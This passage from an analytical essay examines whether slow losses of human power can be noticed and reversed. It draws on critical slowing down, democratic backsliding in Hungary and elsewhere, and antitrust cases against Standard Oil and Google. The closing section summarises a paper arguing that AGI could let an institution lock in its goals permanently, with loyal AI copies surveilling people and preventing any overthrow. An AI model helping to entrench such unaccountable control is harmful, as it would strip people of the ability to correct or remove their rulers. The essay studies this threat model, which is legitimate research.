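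Another reader of the post pointed out that this test could miss failures of the institutions around officials. An official might spot a mistake but keep quiet for fear of legal liability, or report it to a department that takes months to act. A good test would therefore follow each planted error until someone corrected the decision, and measure the response time (R) as well as the detection lag (L).

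The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* aims to collect indicators of AI's influence over the economy, culture and society, along with news related to gradual disempowerment. This helps people follow how quickly AI is spreading. But AI's influence can grow without people losing any, as Bales argued about AI systems that gain power to do things. Measuring a loss of human influence would also require data on people and institutions, such as the share of planted errors that officials correct, or how long an agency can run without its AI systems.

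*The AI Power Disparity Index*, a proposal published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, would instead track the power of those who shape AI, which is closer to the concern about concentrated power. It might show that a few companies were gaining more power than the rest, but disparity could still be low if every company had equal power and no person controlled any of them.

### Slow recovery as a warning sign

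Some researchers hope to detect an approaching point of no return without measuring power. They rely on critical slowing down, the tendency of some systems to recover more slowly from shocks as they near a tipping point. For example, a lake that is close to turning permanently murky takes longer to clear after a storm than a healthy lake does.

A simple equation shows why. Let x be a system's distance from its normal state, such as the gap between this year's public trust in the courts and its usual level:

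x(t+1) = φx(t) + noise

The noise represents new shocks, and φ (phi) is the share of this year's gap that remains next year. If φ is 0.5, half the effect of a scandal fades within a year. As φ approaches 1, old shocks linger and new ones pile up on top of them, so x wanders further from normal. If the noise has a variance of σ² and is independent from year to year, the variance V of x satisfies V = φ²V + σ² once it has settled down. This gives

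V = σ² / (1 − φ²)

With σ² set to 1, the results are:

| φ | Share of a shock left after five years | Variance of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 50.3 |

The shocks are the same size in every row, but the variance rises almost fortyfold. At φ = 1 the shocks never fade, and the variance grows without limit. Researchers therefore look for rising variance and for a rising correlation between one year's value and the next. In this equation, that correlation equals φ.

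Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021) looked for these signs in a real society in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*. Pueblo farmers in what is now the US Southwest repeatedly abandoned established ways of life before the Spanish arrived. Tree rings date their building timbers to the year, which gave the researchers an annual record of construction. In this record, they found signs of critical slowing down before repeated transformations. Archaeologists have also found increasing violence towards the end of the periods between transformations and, in some cases, growing inequality. Scheffer and colleagues conclude that slow internal changes had made these societies fragile, so that a drought or another shock could transform them.

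This is some of the best evidence that slow erosion can leave a measurable trace, but the researchers knew when each period had ended. *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) reports simulations of systems that could change state purely by chance. In the systems selected because they had changed, the usual warning signs appeared beforehand more often than they should have. Studying only societies that collapsed can therefore make the method look better than it is. A fair test would also count how often the same signs appeared in societies that did not collapse.

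The method can also miss sudden changes. In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (2016), Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues examined major American and European stock markets over the previous century and found no critical slowing down before the great crashes. Variability did rise, but they warn that it can also give false alarms. Variance alone is ambiguous because larger shocks can raise it as much as a higher φ can. In the equation, if φ is 0.5, doubling the typical size of the shocks raises the variance from 1.3 to 5.3, about the same as raising φ to 0.9 and leaving the shocks unchanged.

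Too little data is another problem. With 20 annual observations and a true φ of 0.8, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±0.26, so researchers couldn't tell a stable system from one that had almost stopped recovering. The Pueblo record covers centuries, but Hadshar's Apex story covers only six years. Daily figures would help only with things that change from day to day, so even a thousand daily surveys would reveal little about how firmly a court will stand up to a president.

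Even a reliable warning of this kind would work much better for Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which societies recover badly from shocks, than for Kulveit's. If AI systems restored power within minutes of a blackout and calmed every bank run within hours, φ would fall, and the society would look more resilient each year even as its people lost influence.

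## What past cases of slow power loss show

No society has yet lost control to AI, so the best evidence on whether people notice and reverse a slow loss of power comes from democratic backsliding, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power. Researchers have followed many such cases from beginning to end.

### From coups to legal erosion

During the Cold War, soldiers who overthrew a democracy often stayed in power for years without promising to leave. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, found that such open seizures of power had become much rarer. In the 1990s, five elected leaders seized extra power by suspending the constitution, but between 2000 and 2013 this happened in only one democracy, Niger. The share of successful coups that came with a promise of new elections rose from 35% before 1990 to 85% afterwards.

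Slower methods took their place. One is what Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, in which an elected leader weakens checks on their power one at a time through new laws, referendums and decrees, and can claim a democratic mandate for each step. Turkey's 2010 referendum let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over the body that oversees judges, and within six months more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts. Leaders also tilt elections long before polling day by keeping rivals off the ballot or off television, so that the vote looks fair.

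Bermeo argues that piecemeal changes provoke only fragmented resistance. New electoral districts are too dull to draw street protests, and a government can dismiss the judges and journalists who object as special interests. Haggard (2021) drew on sixteen cases in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* and also concluded that small abuses divide and disorient oppositions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) similarly argues that defenders of democracy are prepared for violent takeovers but have trouble interpreting threats that arrive through legal procedures.

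But the shift happened partly because defences against coups improved. Foreign donors began to cut aid after coups, so ambitious leaders chose methods that carried no such penalty. Bermeo also prefers the new mix of threats to the old one, because slow erosion leaves standing some institutions that can correct the others. She gave two hopeful examples from late 2015. Venezuela's opposition had just won a supermajority in the legislature, and Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, had announced that he would not run again. Ten years later, the V-Dem Institute's annual *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies Ecuador as a democracy but places Venezuela among the least democratic countries in the world.

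### Why waiting can be rational

*Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities* (Luo and Przeworski, 2019) uses a mathematical model to study why people don't react in time to a series of steps that will eventually harm them. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which voters see everything the government does.

Voters want a policy at position 0, and the incumbent prefers one somewhere between 0 and 1. At each election he faces a challenger who prefers either 0 or −1, and −1 is further from what voters want than the incumbent's position. The voters' loss is the square of the distance between the policy they get and the one they want. The incumbent can also tilt the system in his own favour. The chance that he stays in office even if voters reject him, s, starts at zero and rises each time he does this.

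Suppose the incumbent stands at 0.5, so he costs voters 0.25 per term, and today's challenger is an extremist who would cost them 1. Keeping the incumbent saves them 0.75 now, but lets him raise s to 0.2. That will matter only when a good challenger comes along. If half of all challengers are good, the expected cost at each later election is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.025

Even over ten later elections, this adds up to only 0.25, so voters sensibly keep the incumbent and wait for someone better. If the next three challengers are also extremists, voters keep him each time for the same reason, and s reaches 0.8. When a good challenger finally appears, a vote against the incumbent has only a one-in-five chance of removing him.

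Luo and Przeworski find that democracies can backslide in two ways. Voters can knowingly let a very appealing leader erode democracy. A very unpopular leader erodes it because he has no other way to stay in office, and in a polarised country voters oppose him whoever the challenger is. Democracy is safest when opposing politicians are neither very appealing nor very unappealing.

The voters in this model lose control even though nobody deceives them and the detection lag is zero, so "stealth", as the process is often called, is the wrong word for it. In an earlier account, *Subversion by Stealth* (2019), Przeworski concluded that opposition can work only if citizens anticipate the cumulative effect of many steps. The later model gives a more pessimistic result, because its voters can look ahead and still consent. The worked example assumes that the incumbent's policies stay the same however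 secure he becomes, but a ruler who can no longer lose may become corrupt or cruel. Voters who overlook this danger will accept too little in return for giving up their power.

Hidden information plays a larger role in other models that Grillo and colleagues review. In one, voters can't tell whether a leader who wants broad reforms is an ideologue or secretly an autocrat, and they may regret their choice when they find out. In another, opposition politicians can see more than the public but also want the leader's job, so they are tempted to give false warnings. They have reason to do this more often when citizens respond more readily to warnings.

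### How many voters punish their own side

In a 2020 study, the political scientists Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested how much voters will give up to protect democracy. They asked about 1,700 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary candidates for a state legislature, who differed in party, policies and background. Some candidates also held an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party or ignoring court rulings by judges the other party had appointed. Graham and Svolik assigned these traits at random, so they could measure how much support candidates lost by holding an undemocratic position.

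In a survey that asked people to choose between candidates, those who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7% of their vote on average. The loss fell to 3.5% in match-ups that resembled real elections, where the candidates belong to different parties and hold their parties' usual views. A candidate heading for 55% of the vote in such an election could therefore take an undemocratic position and still win. Only about 13% of respondents would abandon an undemocratic candidate of their own party if that meant voting for the other party.

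Graham and Svolik also studied a real election, the 2017 special election in Montana. The Republican candidate assaulted a reporter the day before the election, after many people had already voted by post. They compared postal votes with votes cast on election day and found that mainly the politically moderate precincts punished him.

The respondents had read about the undemocratic conduct moments before choosing, so they knew about it. This is strong evidence that detecting such conduct sooner would not be enough by itself, at least in a polarised two-party system. Still, 3.5% of voters can decide a close election.

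The order of violations may also matter. In another survey experiment, respondents punished a governor sooner when his violations went from severe to mild than when the same violations went from mild to severe. This supports the idea that gradual escalation protects a leader, but mixing mild and severe violations in no particular order could protect him just as well.

### Hungary from 2010 to 2026

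Hungary was once a model of post-communist democracy, according to *The Anatomy of Backsliding* in Political Violence at a Glance. In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution without any other party's agreement.

| Year | Main legal and institutional steps | Reactions from outside |
|---|---|---|
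| 2010–11 | Parliament creates a media council with nine-year terms, enlarges the Constitutional Court, and passes a new constitution and electoral law | The Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional lawyers, criticises the new constitution within months |
| 2012 | A law lowering judges' retirement age from 70 to 62 takes effect | The EU's highest court rules against it in November |
| 2018 | Pro-government owners hand more than 400 media outlets to one foundation | The European Parliament begins a procedure that could suspend Hungary's voting rights |
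| 2019 | The government takes over the Academy of Sciences' research institutes | Freedom House lowers Hungary from Free to Partly Free |
| 2020–22 | Parliament grants emergency powers during the pandemic | The EU freezes billions of euros in funding in December 2022 |

Specialists noticed quickly, the lawyers within months, but Freedom House took nine years to change Hungary's category, and the largest financial penalty came after twelve. V-Dem first announced in 2020 that Hungary had become an electoral autocracy, a regime that holds multiparty elections without the freedoms that make them fair. Nord and colleagues now date that change to 2018. Even a correct and fairly quick response could come too late. By the time the EU court ruled on the judges' retirement age, the judges had already left, and most never returned to their old posts.

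Hungarian voters also had plenty of warning. As Svolik points out in *Polarization versus Democracy*, the opposition and the press loudly criticised Orbán's illiberal leanings throughout his first two terms after 2010. Many voters supported him anyway. In 2014 his party, Fidesz, won 45% of the vote and, helped by the new electoral law, kept two-thirds of the seats.

Orbán lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar, who had broken with the Fidesz circle only two years earlier. Magyar's Tisza party won a two-thirds majority of its own, magnified by the same electoral system that had favored Orbán in his victories. Hungarians removed Orbán peacefully about six years after V-Dem had stopped counting the country as a democracy, which is important evidence against the idea that slow erosion soon becomes irreversible.

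The size of the victory affects what the new government can undo. Fidesz had put many rules into laws that parliament can change only by a two-thirds vote, and had given long terms to constitutional judges, the chief prosecutor and media regulators. A government with 55% of the seats would have had to work with those rules and officials for years. Poland's government has had similar difficulty since it replaced a backsliding government in 2023, because presidents from the opposing camp could veto its laws.

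Magyar's majority can rewrite the laws, but removing Orbán's appointees before their terms end would repeat the method that weakened the courts. Leaving them in place would let the old government keep influencing decisions. A parliamentary vote also can't quickly rebuild closed newspapers or win back their journalists' readers. Orbán's business allies still own companies that grew on public contracts.

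### Legal changes draw weaker penalties

Several presidents have recently extended their rule in full public view. In July 2026, Zimbabwe's president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, signed an amendment that lengthened the current presidential and parliamentary terms from five to seven years, delaying the next election from 2028 to 2030. Parliament will also choose future presidents in place of voters, according to CIVICUS's *Autocracy by legal means* (2026). In Djibouti, parliament removed the presidential age limit of 75 in October 2025, which allowed the 78-year-old president to win a sixth term the following April with an official 97.8% of the vote. Chad abolished presidential term limits the same October. El Salvador had abolished its limits in July 2025, after its governing party replaced the constitutional judges and the new court allowed the president to run again despite a ban.

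A coup can get a country suspended from the African Union, but Pousadela (2026) reports in *The Legal Path to Autocracy* that presidents who rewrite the rules have so far faced no penalties. These changes were detected almost immediately, since everyone could read the amendments, but other governments had no agreed response to them.

Harsher penalties might not have reversed the changes. The African Union suspended Burkina Faso after its 2022 coups and Niger after its 2023 coup, and soldiers still rule both countries. Bermeo's evidence suggests that sanctions are better at deterring coups than at reversing them. A comparable rule against extending a sitting president's term might deter some presidents, but most of the countries that made the latest changes were already autocracies, so these cases show more about how rulers entrench themselves than about how democracies fall.

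### How V-Dem measures democracy

V-Dem asks experts on each country to judge things that can't be counted the way votes can, such as whether courts are independent and whether journalists censor themselves. The experts usually answer on a scale from 0 to 4. A statistical model adjusts for differences in how strict they are, and V-Dem combines the results into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Liberal Democracy Index covers elections, freedom of speech and association, checks on the government, and equality before the law.

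V-Dem identifies backsliding by looking for yearly declines of more than 0.01 in an index of electoral democracy. If these add up to more than 0.1 within several years, researchers record an episode and date it from the start of the decline. A slow decline therefore enters the count late. Nord and colleagues identified ten new cases in 2025. The decline had begun only a year earlier in the United States and Kuwait, but nine years earlier in Cambodia and twelve in Croatia. The high threshold prevents false alarms, and a slow decline also leaves more years to respond after it crosses the threshold.

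For 2025, Nord and colleagues count 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic. They classify 92 countries as autocracies and 87 as democracies, with 74% of the world's people living in the autocracies. They estimate that democracy for the average person has fallen back to its 1978 level. Their democracy index is 10% below its 2012 peak if every country counts equally, and 30% below its 2003 peak if countries are weighted by population. The weighted decline is larger mainly because very large countries such as India have become less democratic.

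Leaders can also concentrate power quickly through legal means. Nord and colleagues lower the United States' democracy score from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, a decline that took more than four years under Orbán in Hungary. They find only six larger one-year drops since 2000, five from military coups and the sixth from a president's seizure of power in Tunisia.

### Are the experts too pessimistic?

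The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2023 that more objective indicators show little global decline in democracy. These include how often governing parties lose elections, how large their margins are, and whether leaders evade term limits. Even within V-Dem's data, the more factual components look steadier. The right to vote has remained close to universal, and the index of whether voters choose their officials rose somewhat from 1980 to the mid-2010s, then dipped slightly. Little and Meng suggested that years of alarming news about democracy might have made experts rate it more harshly.

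V-Dem researchers replied that the objective indicators leave out much of what backsliding leaders do, and that their own tests found little sign of experts becoming harsher. Bermeo's account supports the first point, since leaders who tilt elections in advance do it so that the elections look normal. But the critics are right that these judgments are hard. *Who Decides What Is Democratic* notes that researchers have disagreed for thirty years about how to classify Russia and Venezuela, and that "stealth" measures are especially hard to judge.

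Przeworski defines democracy as a system in which voters can choose and remove governments through elections. By that test, Hungary was still a democracy in April 2026, although V-Dem had called it an autocracy since 2020. But nobody could be sure of this until Orbán lost and left, so the test is reliable mainly in hindsight. Expert judgments like V-Dem's give earlier warnings but more false alarms. They also describe real damage, such as the loss of independent courts, that a country can suffer while its elections still work. In *Professor Przeworski*, an interview with Gultasli, Przeworski denies that there is a worldwide crisis of democracy.

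### How often countries recover

Kaufman (2024) observes in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* that researchers have studied why democracies decline more than how they recover. *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown* argues that scholars overestimate the danger of backsliding because they concentrate on countries such as Turkey and Venezuela, where the leader won. *Why Democracies Survive*, which covers 1920 to 2019, found that democracies that backslid survived more often than they broke down, and that wealth and party competition protected them most.

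V-Dem calls a recovery a U-turn if democratic gains begin within five years of the decline ending. In a 2025 article, Marina Nord and other V-Dem researchers found that 52% of democratic declines since 1900 had turned into U-turns, as had 73% of those in the last 30 years. About 90% of the U-turns restored the earlier level of democracy or improved on it.

Many recoveries don't last, however. Among countries that have gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994, nearly 90% failed to keep their restored level of democracy for five years. The earlier 90% figure describes whether countries recovered, while this one describes whether those that had become authoritarian kept their recovery. Recoveries fail partly because repressive laws can remain in force after the government that passed them has gone. Zambia is a recent example of a fragile recovery. Nord and colleagues still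 count it as a U-turn, but say it is already declining again.

Current cases look worse than the historical average. Of the 44 countries now in decline, 28 began as democracies, and 15 of those have become autocracies. Eight of the other 13 entered the list only in the last two years, so 15 of the 20 longer-running cases have become autocracies. But this sample leaves out countries that have recovered, such as Brazil, so it makes decline look less reversible than it is.

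People may also be getting better at responding to democratic backsliding. The political scientist Javier Corrales argued in 2026 that a "pushback era" has begun, because many oppositions can now identify backsliding when it starts. Hungary's election fits that description, although its opposition took sixteen years to win.

### Recovery after coups

Coups tend to either fail quickly or succeed for a long time. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half failed. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, legislators didn't have to study the problem before acting. They reached parliament that night and voted the declaration down within hours.

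Successful coups are much harder to undo. Bermeo studied twelve coups between 1990 and 2012 whose leaders overthrew a democracy and promised new elections. The wait for a vote ranged from five months in Honduras to more than six years in Gambia, Pakistan and Fiji. Haiti's elected president returned only after a foreign intervention. The coup leaders or their favoured candidates won half of the later elections that Western observers considered acceptable. Only Lesotho later improved its political rights and civil liberties substantially.

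These figures suggest that slow erosion is easier to reverse than a successful coup, but not necessarily easier than a coup attempt. The comparison is also uneven, because a coup that collapses within hours still counts as an attempt, while a leader whose plans a court blocks early never reaches V-Dem's threshold. Counting those early failures would make slow erosion look less dangerous.

Leaders who concentrate power slowly can rule for about as long as those who seize it suddenly. Chile's generals held power for sixteen and a half years after their 1973 coup, and Orbán governed for sixteen years after his election in 2010. But the generals killed thousands of people, while Orbán's opponents could still campaign against him.

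### Did kings lose their power quietly?

Kulveit's example, the British monarchy's loss of power, was slower than any of these. He presents it as quiet, but his critics say British kings gave way because they feared violence.

England's Parliament won its supremacy by force in the 17th century, but some royal powers later lapsed without a fight. Queen Anne was the last monarch to refuse assent to a bill, in 1708, though no law has ever abolished the power to do so. William IV was the last to dismiss a government, in 1834. No one could have known at the time that either occasion was the last, and gradual disempowerment might be just as hard to recognize as it happens.

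A peaceful concession can still depend on a threat. In March 1848, with revolutions spreading across Europe, a large crowd marched to the royal palace in Copenhagen to demand a new government. Denmark's king had already dismissed his ministers, and he gave up absolute rule without bloodshed. A researcher who classified cases by counting battles would record this as a quiet loss of power and miss that the king had good reason to fear refusing.

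Kings also lost power because powerful people stopped needing them. Medieval kings claimed complete authority but relied on their nobles, who needed a royal court to settle their disputes. On this account, once kings tried to rule without the nobles' consent, the nobles had less reason to keep them. Some aristocrats also came to agree with writers who argued for giving more power to the people. The monarchy therefore shows how power can fade without anyone noticing the last time it is used, but it is not a good example of people surrendering power without a struggle.

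## Can entrenched power be reversed in time?

Hungary's voters removed Orbán after sixteen years, but many power holders become harder to remove the longer they stay. A correction that would have been easy in year two may be nearly impossible by year twenty, even if everyone can see what has gone wrong.

### How power becomes entrenched

Some advantages grow by themselves. When people use a search engine, their clicks show which results were useful, so the engine with the most users has the most evidence for improving its results. Better results then attract more users. Economists call this increasing returns. Such an advantage doesn't always last. Blockbuster's network of video shops was a huge barrier to competitors until people could watch films over the internet.

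A successful company can also buy political protection. *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the banking family that ruled Florence, in which companies use money to gain political power and then use that power to make more money. Market power gives a company the means to influence politicians and a stronger motive to do so, because a monopoly has more profits for a government to take than a corner shop does, and it has to worry about angry voters and politically connected rivals.

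Cash plays a surprisingly small part in corporate political influence. Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, about 0.02% of its revenue. Zingales thinks the unspoken promise of a future job can work better, but only if the company looks certain to survive. During the financial crisis, a hint of a job at Citigroup had little influence because the bank might fail, while JPMorgan Chase could make the same hint credibly. Looking permanent therefore gives a company more influence.

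Zingales suggests judging companies' influence by what they get rather than what they spend. This is sensible, but it makes his theory hard to disprove, because companies sometimes get what they want for good reasons. He does cite one study that measures influence more directly. In it, Lambert found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to take enforcement action against banks that lobbied, though other differences between the banks could explain part of this gap.

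Power holders can also change the rules that limit them. The East India Company received a 15-year trading monopoly in 1600. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the competitor to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million, and the government renewed its monopoly. Through more lobbying and bribes, the company kept its monopoly on most goods until 1813 and on tea until 1833.

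Zingales's modern example is copyright, which Congress extended whenever Disney's rights to Mickey Mouse were about to expire. The extensions covered authors who were already dead, and a longer copyright can't encourage them to write more. But Congress did not extend copyright terms again after Zingales wrote this, and the earliest Mickey Mouse films lost their protection in 2024.

A power holder can be protected by other people's dependence on it, even if it does nothing to defend itself. A Treasury that needs a company's loans will hesitate to abolish the company. Lost skills have a similar effect. Suppose a tax office has run on one supplier's software for twenty years, and everyone who knew how to collect taxes without it has retired. A court could order the office to change suppliers, but the remaining staff still wouldn't know how to collect taxes without the old software.

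Zingales thinks the circle can be broken. The United States banned corporate donations to federal candidates in 1907, strengthened its competition law in 1914, and broke up large banking and electricity groups in the 1930s. By his account, these reforms restored the balance between business and the state, but they took four decades.

### Standard Oil

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in 1870, when his business had roughly 10% of American oil refining. By about 1880 it had around 90%, partly because it bought competitors and negotiated secret discounts from the railways.

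People noticed quickly, and a committee of New York's legislature exposed the railway discounts in 1879. In 1892, Ohio's highest court ordered the Ohio company to leave the trust through which its owners ran the group. The owners reorganised in response, and in 1899 they put the group under a holding company in New Jersey, where the law was friendlier. The federal government sued in 1906 and won in the Supreme Court in May 1911, about 32 years after the New York hearings.

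By the time the court acted, competition had cut Standard Oil's share to about 64%. Prospectors had found oil in Texas and elsewhere, and new companies such as Gulf and Texaco had grown up around it. This is good evidence that a 90% share isn't necessarily irreversible, though it helped that Standard Oil didn't control the new oil fields.

The court's order split Standard Oil into 34 companies, but each shareholder received a proportional stake in every one of them. Rockefeller had owned about a quarter of the parent company, so he now owned about a quarter of each new company. This extreme form of common ownership gave the owners little reason to want the companies to compete. Share prices rose sharply after the break-up. Ron Chernow, his biographer, estimated that Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million in 1911 to $900 million in 1913.

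The break-up ended one head office's control of the industry, and the companies became real competitors as their ownership spread out over the following decades. But the break-up also left the owners with more money to spend on political influence than before. If wealth sustains Zingales's circle, breaking up a company without reducing its owners' wealth only partly interrupts it.

### The Google search case

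Google's dominance of search grew much more slowly than Standard Oil's dominance of refining. Google handled 80% of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90% by 2020, a rise of about one percentage point a year. It paid phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026) puts the payments at tens of billions of dollars a year.

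Regulators had investigated Google long before they sued. In 2012, staff at the Federal Trade Commission concluded that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search, but the commissioners unanimously closed the case a few months later. Zingales points out that employees of Google and associated organisations visited the White House 427 times between January 2009 and October 2015. The visits don't prove that Google influenced the decision. If it did, it only delayed a lawsuit, because a later administration took it to court.

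| Date | Step | Years since the suit |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | The Justice Department and a group of states sue | 0 |
| August 2024 | Judge Amit Mehta rules that Google illegally maintained its monopoly | 3.8 |
| September 2025 | Mehta decides on remedies | 4.9 |
| January–February 2026 | Google appeals, followed by the government and the states | 5.3 |
| October 2026 | The Justice Department files its final brief | 6.0 |

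Mehta's remedies last six years, about as long as the litigation has taken so far. They require Google to share some of its data and search results with competitors. But he did not make Google sell its Chrome browser, and Google can still pay to be the default search engine. Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) describes the limits on Google's contracts as modest.

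The judge declined to ban the payments partly because ending them could badly hurt the companies that receive them, such as Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Dependence on a monopoly's payments can therefore protect the monopoly even after it has lost in court. The Justice Department argues in its brief that the judge put concern for these companies ahead of restoring competition. The states complain that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

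Google denies there is anything to correct. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that the company told the appeals court, "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." If Google is right, the long process has protected a company that won customers by being better. Courts are slow partly because they give the accused a fair hearing, so a faster response would also bring more mistakes.

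The appeal is still undecided more than six years after the suit and about fourteen years after the trade commission's staff reached their conclusion. Both sides asked the court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The losing side could then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

The search monopoly judgment has already begun to change how Google operates while the company appeals, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. But stronger measures look unlikely. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that American regulators have lost all three of their attempts to break up major technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

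New technology may do more than the courts to weaken Google's hold on search, as it did in the oil industry. ChatGPT appeared two years after the suit began and gave people another way to look things up. It could weaken Google as the Texas oil fields weakened Standard Oil, or Google could use its position in search to win in AI too. Mehta took the second possibility seriously enough to include some of Google's AI products in his remedies.

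In both cases, people recognised the concentration early, and most of the delay came from the response time (R) rather than the detection lag (L). This counts against the part of the thesis that blames late recognition. Zingales gives an example of the opposite, in which the chemical company DuPont delayed liability by more than 30 years by hiding information about the pollution of a water supply in West Virginia.

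### Control disclosed in advance at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed who would control it in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the filing creates five classes of common stock but offers only one for sale. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects most of the board. The seven co-founders, through a company of their own, hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all other matters.

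An investor who bought all the other shares would still have only 49.9% of those votes. The founders' control doesn't depend on their wealth either, since they could give away most of their shares without losing the vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The founders lose control if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave. The trust's power has no end date, though it can be amended.

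This concentration of power is visible from the start, but outside shareholders still have no ordinary way to reverse it.

Such a structure can have a good purpose. Founders who can't be outvoted could delay a dangerous product even if investors wanted the profits, but they could also release one over everyone's objections. The structure entrenches control of only a company, so investors can still refuse to buy the shares, customers can leave, and governments can regulate the company or take it to court. These outside checks matter more when the internal ones are weak, and they would be less effective if customers and governments came to depend on the company.

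### How much time recognition leaves

A simple calculation shows how growth and recognition interact. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose one company's share of some important activity grows steadily at a rate g. People recognise the danger when the share reaches D, and nobody can reverse it once it reaches P, the point of no return. After t years, a share that started at D has grown to De^(gt). Setting this equal to P gives the time left to act:

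t = ln(P/D) / g

This is the same as T − L in the earlier condition, so a response succeeds only if it takes less time than t. If the point of no return is 60%, the results are:

| Growth per year | Time left if recognised at 40% | Time left if recognised at 55% | Latest share at which a five-year response can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.1 years | 1.7 years | 47% |
| 10% | 4.1 years | 10 months | 36% |
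| 20% | 2.0 years | 5 months | 22% |
| 50% | 10 months | 2 months | 5% |

The Google case took about five years to get from the suit to the remedies. At 5% growth, a response that slow succeeds if it starts when the company's share is 40%, but not if it starts at 55%. At 50% growth, it would have to start when the company had only 5% of the market. Very few companies with 5% of a market reach 60%, so regulators would mostly be suing companies that posed no danger.

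The calculation supports Davidson's view that slow change leaves more time to respond, as long as people recognise slow and fast change at the same share. For the thesis to hold, slowness must delay recognition a great deal. For example, a share that grows by 5% a year and goes unnoticed until it reaches 55% leaves 1.7 years, the same as a share that grows ten times as fast but is noticed at 25%.

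The model leaves out a lot. The 60% threshold is invented, and Standard Oil passed it in the 1870s without becoming irreversible. Growth also tends to slow as a company runs out of customers to win. If the growth rate falls in proportion to the remaining market, going from 40% to 60% takes about 16 years instead of 8 when g is 5%. A lawsuit may slow a company down long before the case ends, because managers become careful while judges are watching. But the company may also use its growing wealth to prolong the case, so the response time could rise with market share. A government could also pass its own point of no return while the supplier's share stayed the same, because share of sales isn't the same as power.

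Faster growth would matter less if institutions sped up too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that they mostly won't. If AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade, the paper points out, people would still need as much time as they do now to read, argue and sleep. It compares this to living through the technological change of 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

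Institutions also have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance, which may help explain why its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. AI might help lawyers write briefs in an afternoon, but a court that gives each side a month to reply would still take a month. If technology moved ten times as fast, a five-year case would span fifty years of change at today's pace.

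Some of these delays are choices. South Korea's legislators voted down martial law within hours because their constitution already gave them the power to do so. Countries could prepare similar emergency procedures for concentrations of economic power, but a government could abuse them to seize its critics' companies.

### Could AI make a regime permanent?

Every past monopoly and dictatorship could eventually end, if only because its leaders died. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that advanced AI could remove this limit. They assume the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think people could use AGI to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim that this is feasible, not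 that it is likely.

Their argument has three parts. The first is that an institution could preserve its goals perfectly. A written constitution leaves later readers to guess what its authors would have thought about new problems. An AI system that knew the founders' views in detail could answer such questions directly, and the institution could store copies of it all over the world. Copies also protect against errors. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted, independently of the others. With three copies and a majority vote, the chance of a wrong answer is

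3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

With five copies it is about 0.00001, or one in 100,000. Damaged copies can then be replaced from good ones.

The second part is that AI systems could carry out the goals faithfully. Human officials have their own ambitions, but an institution could test AI systems in thousands of simulated situations and regularly reset them to an earlier, trusted state. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy of the original system and ask it whether the current one had strayed from the goals.

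The third part is that nobody could overthrow the institution. If it already dominated the world's economy and armies, its loyal AI systems could watch everyone closely enough to stop a rival from arming. The institution would no longer depend on human soldiers, so a mutiny could not bring it down.

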